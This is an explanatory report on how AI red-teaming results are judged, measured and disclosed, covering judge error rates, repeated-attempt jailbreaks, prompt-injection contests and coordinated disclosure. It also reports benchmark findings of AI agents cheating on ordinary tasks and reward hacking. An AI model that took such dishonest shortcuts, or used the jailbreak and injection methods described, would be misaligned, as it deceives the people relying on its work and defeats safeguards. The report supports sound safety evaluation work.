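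The **context** for judging an attack includes the law. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in which the Cantonese team judged replies by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. By those standards, some prompts written to test malicious use were no longer valid tests.

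For agents, the criteria can specify an observable effect, such as an email reaching an outside address. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the required effect occurred, so an agent that only read a malicious instruction hadn't failed. Such criteria make judging easier, but judges can still make mistakes. When people checked samples of the model judges' decisions, every error they found was a failed attack that had been counted as successful.

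How a study handles disagreement among judges affects what readers learn. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, a senior reviewer settled the final labels, so each reply has one clear answer. Weidinger and colleagues kept all their judges' ratings, which preserves minority objections.

### Scoring the request and the reply

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale separates the two judgments that were mixed up in the political prompts. Graders score what the user asked for before they see the reply. Otherwise the same request looks innocent next to a harmless reply and malicious next to a dangerous one.

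Graders then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A user who receives working code only has to find a victim, but one who receives an explanation also has to write the code. The two scores together determine the severity. For example, a working attack scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, so three harmless-looking answers that add up to a working tool are scored as if the model had provided the tool in one reply.

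Scale also counts wrongful refusals as failures. Its graders write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Scale Labs examined 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in defending computer networks, and models refused 12.2% of them outright.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments and has a commercial interest in persuading them that they need it, but the argument for including harmless prompts doesn't depend on trusting Scale. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals.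 It leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects on which the right reply is a matter of judgment, so it offers little help with the criteria that are hardest to write.

Scale's best-known result used a simpler yes-or-no rule. A model judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. On 1,849 prompts, the worst of six models, an open one, produced violations 44% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time. Most judging errors probably wouldn't close a gap that wide, but they might change the order of the best two models.

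### People, keyword lists and model judges

Human judges can take context into account and notice when a polite reply is dangerous, but they are slow and make mistakes. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled the same 700 replies and agreed on 93.4%. Three model judges agreed with individual experts 88.5% to 97.1% of the time. Some annotators in Vij and colleagues' study changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

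The cheapest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the reply for common refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used 30 such phrases to sort about 215,000 replies at no cost. Any reply of at least ten characters that contained none of the phrases counted as a jailbreak, unless the provider had blocked it. This method wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if the model uses one of the phrases and then complies, and it wrongly counts a polite evasion as a jailbreak if it contains none of them. The second mistake is probably more common in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where Vij and colleagues found that models avoided blunt refusals.

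These errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge gave 64% and 36%.

Model judges can assess meaning, and many studies now rely on them, but their agreement with people varies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, *IndicSafe*'s judge scored 0.64 against human labels. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. The number of labels may explain part of the difference, because *IndicSafe* used four categories and the higher scores are for a choice between safe and unsafe.

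Vij and colleagues compared a model judge's verdicts with those of human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). These rates are worse than they sound because the annotators found, on average, about 15% of one model's replies and 26% of the other's unacceptable. A judge that approved every reply would therefore have disagreed with them only about 21% of the time.

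The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Most languages had few annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

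*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the harshest assessment, compared four published judges with human labels on replies to five kinds of attack. The judges did little better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on the target model. One judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

This result doesn't show that model judges do no better than chance in general, because people labelled only replies that another model judge had already flagged as harmful. They agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of 6,642. The sample therefore left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge can agree closely with people on an ordinary sample and still be near chance on difficult replies. For example, if 90% of replies were obvious refusals, a judge that classified all of those correctly and half of the rest would be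 95% accurate overall.

Adding more judges may not help. On several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

### How judging errors change the rate

Overall accuracy hides two different errors. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula:

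expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In their example, two systems are equally safe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one looks much worse. These error rates produce their result:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

Out of 100 attacks on System A, the judge detects 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 8 of the 50 failures as successes. On System B, it detects 45 successes and wrongly counts 15 failures as successes.

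Something similar happened in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested whether giving agents a memory made them less safe. A human annotator checked a model judge's decisions on 855 pairs of replies, one with memory and one without. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with it (16.5%). Memory raised the share of unsafe replies from 13.3% to 33.6% by the judge's count, but from 9.7% to 20.7% by the annotator's. Memory did make the agents less safe, but the judge's errors nearly doubled the measured effect.

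False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Out of 10,000 attacks, the judge would detect 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 failed attacks. The measured success rate would be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. With this judge, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above that. Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely, since each attempt is another chance for one.

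### Correcting the measured rate

A team that knows the two error rates can work backwards. The formula above is the same as:

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a

Subtracting FPR and dividing by the difference gives:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judges' error rates.

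*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, compared its judge's labels with those of human annotators on 500 replies. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 replies the annotators labeled unsafe and 43 of the 314 they labeled safe, which gives a true positive rate of 0.984 and a false positive rate of 0.137. If the same judge flagged 20% of replies in a new test, the corrected rate would be (0.20 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137), or about 7%.

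The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies every error. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula is undefined. The correction can also fail when the measured rate is close to the FPR, as it is in the rare-failure example. Suppose people check 200 failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10. The best estimate of the FPR is 5%, but anything from about 2.4% to 9% is plausible. The corrected rate could then be as high as 3.9% or fall below zero, which is impossible. Narrowing the corrected rate to within half a percentage point would require checking about 10,000 failed attacks.

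Using error rates from another model is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the correction on quiz questions, where the right answers are known, rather than on jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. In one judge's raw scores it was 12.7 points behind, and after both models were corrected with the same error rates it was 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, for which TPR minus FPR was only 0.09. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting range was too wide to be useful.

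### What the remedies can do

Setting the criteria before testing takes little effort and stops a team from redefining failure once it has seen the results. Detailed guidelines also help people agree, as Röttger and colleagues found with hateful posts. But no team can foresee every reply, and the government institutes had to add a "not applicable" label during their work to handle edge cases. A team that changes a rule midway should rescore the earlier replies and say what changed.

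Any correction requires a sample of replies checked by humans, including some that the judge did not flag, since those may be successes it missed. This is difficult when successful attacks are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a random sample of 200 replies will contain about two successes, too few to estimate the TPR. The team may do better to skip the correction and read every reply the judge flags. In the example above, that would mean reading 585 replies, which would take about 49 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would confirm 90 of the 100 real successes and remove all the false alarms.

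Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. In the memory study, one overall error rate would have hidden that the judge treated the two conditions differently. But separate reporting quickly increases the checking time. Five targets and four methods make 20 combinations, and checking 200 replies for each would take 333 hours. Checking 50 for each would take 83 hours, but would detect only large differences. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 50 failed attacks, its FPR could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. A team that can't check larger samples can still report that a target fails in a particular way, with examples that people have confirmed, and leave out the claim that it is safer than a close rival.

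## What attack success rates can and cannot show

Red teams use their results for two purposes. One is to prove that a failure exists, which takes only a single case that others can reproduce. If an email assistant sends a customer's records to a stranger, and does so again when the team repeats the attack, the company has something to fix, whether the team made ten attempts or ten thousand. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and do not object to it.

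The other purpose is to estimate how often a system fails. That requires a defined population of attacks, just as an unemployment rate requires a defined population of people. Public contests rarely have one. In the 2023 contest at DEF CON, 76% of the submissions that tried to make a chatbot get maths wrong succeeded, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024). But the figure covers only the attempts that contestants submitted, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots got maths wrong.

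### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if each is accurate and both estimate the same quantity. Judging errors, covered in the previous section, mostly affect accuracy. A medical study would fail the second condition if, for example, it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate for the new drug would not show that it is better.

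Chouldechova and colleagues define the attack success rate using a threat model with three parts: success criteria, a distribution of goals, and attack conditions. The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests an attacker might make and how common each one is. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, such as how many attempts are allowed and whether the attacker can practise on the target itself. If two reports differ in any of these parts, their attack success rates are different quantities.

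An attack success rate depends on which goals the testers chose. Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts about adult content and 10% of prompts about hate speech. The model may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content prompts may be harder to handle correctly. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what real users ask. The rate also depends on the test conditions. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models with both single prompts and conversations, and the combined results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone.

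### How extra attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt at a goal has a probability *p* of success. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1% and K is 392, the chance is 98%.

Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak, which varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, with an established method that adds odd strings of characters to the prompt. Against Llama 2 13B, they reported success on 89% of goals for their method and 31% for the older one. But their method drew 392 replies per goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and software picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method drew only one reply per goal.

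A target with a 1% chance of failing on every attempt would therefore score up to 98% with 392 attempts and 1% with a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the older method would also get 392 attempts by trying the intermediate strings it generates. Huang and colleagues' method might still do better, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, sending it each of the 160 prompts written by Chu and colleagues 50 times at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60%, though the two studies used different judges.

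Llama 2 dates from 2023, and many of the prompts were harmless, so the 83% figure doesn't show how current models would behave. It is still a good reason to compare any jailbreak that gets 50 tries with the plain prompt given the same number of tries.

Putting a published single-attempt rate into the formula will usually overestimate how often repeated attempts succeed. Imagine two models that each fail on 20% of single attempts across 100 goals. One has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at every goal, so an attacker who makes ten attempts per goal will achieve about 89 of them. The other always fails on 20 goals and never on the remaining 80, so the attacker will achieve only 20, however many attempts they make.

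Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this in their own tests. Raising the randomness left the single-attempt success rate near 20% at most settings. But many goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one, so the share achieved within 49 attempts rose. A team that reports success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts shows readers how much repeated attempts matter.

### One competition, five numbers

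In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long competition with the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives further figures, as does Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, which appears to describe the same results.

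| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts |
| 4% | One violation in every 25 chats |
| 12.7% | An average success rate, which can't be the share of all attempts |
| 20% to 60% | Failures on the first try against a selected set of attacks, depending on the model |
| 100% | Agents that failed at least once |

All five figures can be accurate, but a headline writer could use them to make the same agents look fairly safe or hopeless. The 20% to 60% range is high partly because the organisers selected attacks from the competition for the test set instead of including every attempt. The 100% figure shows little more than that at least one attack worked on each agent. The models received about 80,000 attempts each on average, so even a fairly robust agent with a weakness that appears once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed at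 least once.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a team tests 300 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make it less likely. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this bound.

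If a system handles a million conversations a day, an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the team would need to run about three million tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the 300 prompts are ten prompts with 30 rewordings each, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and the upper bound for ten is 26%. The bound applies only to the kind of use the team sampled, so 300 conversations without a failure with English-speaking office workers give no bound for teenagers writing in Hindi. If the judge misses failures, the true bound is higher.

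An attack success rate measured on a random sample of prompts estimates the average case. It can miss the worst case, which an adaptive attacker looks for by changing approach after each refusal. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 works every time. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online, and it will then make up far more than one in 10,000 of the prompts the system receives.

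When skilled red teamers find no successful attack, that is better evidence about attackers than the same result from randomly sampled attacks, because attackers also search for the worst case. But the 1% bound doesn't apply to red teamers' work, because they don't choose their attacks at random. They can report only who searched, how, and for how long.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Few teams can run three million tests before a release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that draws 999 refusals may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The researchers therefore estimate each prompt's probability of drawing a harmful reply, rather than marking it as a pass when the model refuses. They then measure how the highest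 probability grows as they add prompts, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each probability is written as 10 to a negative power, and the method assumes that the size of that power shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. A drop from 5 to 3 is a factor of 0.6, so the next two values are 1.8 and 1.08.

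| Number of prompts | Power of 10 | Highest probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.08 | 8.3% |

In this example, no tested prompt worked more than about once in a thousand tries, yet the forecast warns of one that would work once in twelve. (The real method fits a line through the ten highest results instead of using two points.)

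Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of tests, some using only 100 prompts, 72% of the forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can encourage a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

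Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting whole replies. In a smaller trial with whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether the worst prompt would work in more than half of attempts, and it was correct 75% of the time.

The same probabilities give the risk of at least one failure when every prompt has a different chance:

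1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt succeeds can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 prompts each independently have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Such forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt, or people who start using a model in new ways. Their forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, while a popular model receives billions a day.

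*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a newer method, which used 30% of 7,725 prompts to forecast the worst result in the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the prompts were 309 requests with 25 rewordings each. A random split puts versions of almost every request on both sides, so the test shows only that the method can handle new wordings of requests it has already seen.

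### Measuring the attacker's effort

When attackers are determined, it may be more useful to measure how much work a successful attack takes than how often attacks succeed. A natural measure is the number of expert hours before the first serious finding. A company could compare that with the time a real attacker might be willing to spend.

An estimate of the average time needed to break a system has to include the people who found nothing. Suppose five experts attack a system. Three succeed, after 4, 10 and 30 hours, and two give up after 40 hours each. Averaging the three successful times gives about 15 hours. Dividing all 124 hours by the three successes gives about 41, which is fairer because it counts the 80 hours that produced nothing. Even that figure is very rough, since the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 200 hours if the chance of success is the same in every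 hour. A useful estimate would require far more experts than most companies can hire.

Attempts are easier to count than hours, but a success rate per attempt can hide large differences between testers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 red teamers sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or once every 36 messages. Only 1,179 of the red teamers (26%) ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe a typical tester or the best ones.

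Effort measures also go out of date quickly. A jailbreak might take an expert 40 hours to invent, but once it's online, anyone who finds it can copy and paste it.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 to publish safety results for leading models. It covers 17 benchmarks, whose rates measure different things. The prompt-injection figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

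| Test | What the rate counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Chance of a break within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| Jailbreaks for help with chemical weapons | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
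| Public contest, November 2026 | Share of attempts that succeeded | GPT-6.1 Terra 0.3%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 11.4% |

The cheating rates measure how often an agent doing an ordinary task takes a dishonest shortcut when it has the opportunity. They aren't attack success rates, because nobody attacks the agent.

Nvidia's Nemotron model has an attack success rate of 94.3% in one row and 11.4% in another. The attacks were different, but the number of attempts could account for most of the gap. If every attempt had an independent 11.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 84% of the time. The effect of repeated attempts is easily lost in retelling. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the 94.3% as a share of 15 attempts, but that would be 14.1 attempts, which isn't a whole number.

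The cheating results show that some models cheat far more than others in these scenarios, since the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be chance. They are less useful for ranking the models that cheated least. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% fall just outside that range, and both scores are also uncertain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but more repeats can't make up for having only 25 scenarios.

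The results also don't show how often a model would cheat on a particular company's work, because the rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. On CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the same Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a larger difference between tasks, with OpenAI's o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set and over 43 times as often on another.

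A company also needs to know how often its agents will have an opportunity to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a day and one task in 20 offers a dishonest shortcut, they have 500 opportunities a day. They would cheat about four times a day at a rate of 0.8% and 314 times at 62.8%.

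Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions, the way Chouldechova and colleagues checked Chu and colleagues' prompts. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its own public tests and keeps editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's Nemotron did poorly on prompt injection, which is at least some evidence that the partnership didn't lead to a good score.

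### What to report with a rate

The UK's AI Security Institute set a good example in July 2026 when it measured cheating in hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute found that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and called its results lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. From those counts, readers can calculate that the rate of detected cheating is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, if the runs were independent. GPT-5.5's 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% are too close to GPT-5.4's rate to rank the three models.

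For attacks, a reader needs a few more facts. The invented example below uses the email assistant from the section on deployed systems.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and date | The assistant with its usual filters on, 2 to 13 November 2026 |
| Success criteria and judge | Private data reaches an outside address without approval; software checks the outgoing mail |
| Goals | 120 goals, drawn at random from a list of 900 kinds of data theft |
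| Attackers and conditions | Two security experts with a published brief, who could hide text in emails and see the assistant's replies |
| Attempts per goal | 10, all used even after a success |
| Counts | At least one success on 18 of 120 goals; 31 successes in 1,200 attempts |
| Uncertainty | 15% of goals, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 22% |

Without the row on attempts, the company could advertise a 2.6% attack success rate while a critic quoted 15% from the same exercise.

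One paragraph is enough to explain how an attack success rate was calculated, yet Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. A team usually can't fix this afterwards unless it kept detailed records. If it saved the result of every attempt, it can later calculate the rate for one try or for ten and compare it with a rival's published rate.

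## Disclosing findings and protecting outside testers

A red team's records are useful to many people besides the developer. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know how it failed in testing. A regulator wants to know whether it could help someone build a weapon, and researchers want to check how the team reached its results. But attackers can copy a working jailbreak from the records. The records may also contain private data that the target leaked during the test, and they may embarrass the developer. Security and privacy are good reasons to withhold details, unlike embarrassment, but outsiders often can't tell which of these explains a company's silence.

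### Matching the details to the reader

A team can write several versions of its report instead of choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For the email assistant in the earlier examples, four versions would cover most needs.

| Version | Main readers | What they need | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Users, journalists, other companies | Scope, method, main results and open problems | Working prompts and private data |
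| Client report | Companies that use the assistant | Failures that could affect their own set-up, and what they can do about them | Prompts that still work, other clients' data |
| Research record | Outside researchers who have signed an agreement | Enough prompts, replies and verdicts to check the rates | Private data and the most dangerous replies |
| Full technical record | The developer, regulators and government testers | Every prompt, reply and setting | Personal data that nobody needs for the repair |

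Government testers sometimes get much more than a written report. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that the company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Such access allows much harder tests, but publishing the same material would help attackers, so the public has to rely on what the institute is free to say.

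### What a report can include without the prompts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that companies' reports on their own red teaming are often impossible to reproduce and earn little trust. Missing prompts are part of the problem, but readers also need to know who did the testing, how long they had and what they could access. Suppose two companies both announce that their red teams found no serious failures, but one gave two engineers a chat window for a day, while the other gave 20 specialists six weeks and access to the product's tools. The second result is far stronger evidence, but readers can't know that unless the companies describe the work, which would hardly help an attacker.

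Such a description should cover the scope, the testers' languages and expertise, their instructions, the number of hours and attempts, the success criteria and the judge's error rates. If the instructions are too dangerous to publish, a summary based on Feffer and colleagues' thirteen dimensions can replace them.

Companies have the most reason to omit unresolved findings, including failures they haven't fixed, have decided to accept or couldn't reproduce. A public summary could say that two high-severity findings remain open and that both involve hidden text in emails. This tells attackers where to look, but hidden text is already one of the first things they would try. For a less familiar weakness, the company could publish only the severity and the kind of harm, then tell its customers privately which feature to switch off.

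### The US study that never came out

In October 2024, red teamers met at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, to attack products from four companies. The main primary record is a short paper by some of the organisers, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the event with an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", which The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies as NIST. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an online exercise with 457 participants. (The Decoder puts attendance at the conference event at around 40.)

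Testers at the event looked for weaknesses in the products and assessed whether AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for red teaming.

The Decoder, citing an August 2025 WIRED report, says the testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also found some of the guide's categories too vague to use.

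The full report never came out, as a participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The reason is less certain. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. NIST did publish Amironesei and colleagues' report on a related pilot in the same programme, ARIA.

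Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 methods were, how often each one worked or how many were variations on the same trick. Company representatives attended, so the four companies could presumably start fixing the weaknesses, but other developers couldn't check their own models for them. Organisations that used NIST's guide couldn't learn which categories had failed in practice. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing, so later teams may have had to repeat some of this work. Kennedy and colleagues' paper describes how the exercise worked but doesn't list what it found.

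Singh and colleagues ask whether the public at such events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Organisers could protect volunteers' work by agreeing on publication terms before testing starts. A contract might let them release a summary that leaves out the prompts if the sponsor hasn't published its own report after six months. Some sponsors would probably refuse to take part on those terms, but volunteers would at least know that before giving up their time.

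### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

An outsider who finds a flaw in a released product has no sponsor to report to. Coordinated disclosure gives the outsider and the company a procedure to follow:

1. **Report.** The tester privately sends the company the full prompt or conversation, with the date, the product version, the settings and the number of attempts and successes.
2. **Acknowledge.** The company confirms that it has the report, names a contact and agrees on a date for publication.
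3. **Reproduce.** The company repeats the attack and decides how serious it is.
4. **Notify others.** The company or the tester warns other developers whose systems may have the same flaw.
5. **Fix.** The company changes the model, the filters or the product's permissions, and the tester tries the attack again.
6. **Publish.** The tester and the company describe the flaw and what users should do.

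Most of these steps are harder with AI. An ordinary software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps under the same conditions, but an attack on a model may work only some of the time. CyberScoop describes one that let researchers take over another user's agent in half of their attempts. If a jailbreak works once in 20 attempts and the company tries it ten times, there is a 60% chance that every attempt will fail, and the company may then close the report. With 60 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. The company also has to test the same system the tester used. Longpre and colleagues point out that a closed model can change while researchers are studying it, and that they often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

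When models share a flaw, it is difficult to decide whom to notify. In the prompt-injection contest described earlier, some attacks worked on many models and others failed on every closed model. A tester can't know how many models a new attack will work on, and each additional company that receives the details could leak them. The maker of a product may also be unable to fix a flaw in a model it rents. It then has to pass the report to the model's developer, and other products that use the model stay exposed in the meantime.

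In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. A standard form would be the easiest place to start, since it could require testers to state how many attempts they made. Shared infrastructure would need more protection, because thieves would want a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks.

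**Incomplete fixes** complicate publication. A programmer can often remove a software bug by correcting the code, but a model trained to refuse one wording of a request may still answer another. Developers also can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Longpre and colleagues say testers usually agree to keep a flaw confidential for a set period, typically 90 days. If the flaw still affects some models after that, publishing the prompt that exploits it helps attackers immediately. Keeping everything secret leaves users unaware of the risk and makes it harder for other researchers to develop defences. A reasonable compromise is to publish the harm, the affected products and the success rate, and to share the prompt only with researchers who agree to protect it. Someone skilled may still work out the attack from that description, so testers may need to publish less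 detail in the most dangerous cases.

Researchers don't agree on norms for disclosing flaws. Longpre and colleagues found that some cautious researchers share their results only with close contacts, which can delay disclosure of the most sensitive flaws.

### Protecting people who report flaws

Coordinated disclosure depends on outsiders being willing to report what they find. In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of red teaming, including jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist who had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start and can't show how common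 suspensions were.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer a safe harbour in two parts. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue testers who follow its rules under the US anti-hacking law or the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Testers must stay within the agreed scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. In the technical part, the company promises not to penalise testers' accounts for this testing and to restore any it suspends by mistake. Longpre and colleagues also say a company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave the companies that discretion at the time.

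A company can promise not to sue outside testers, but only governments can protect them from criminal prosecution. Producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the motive.

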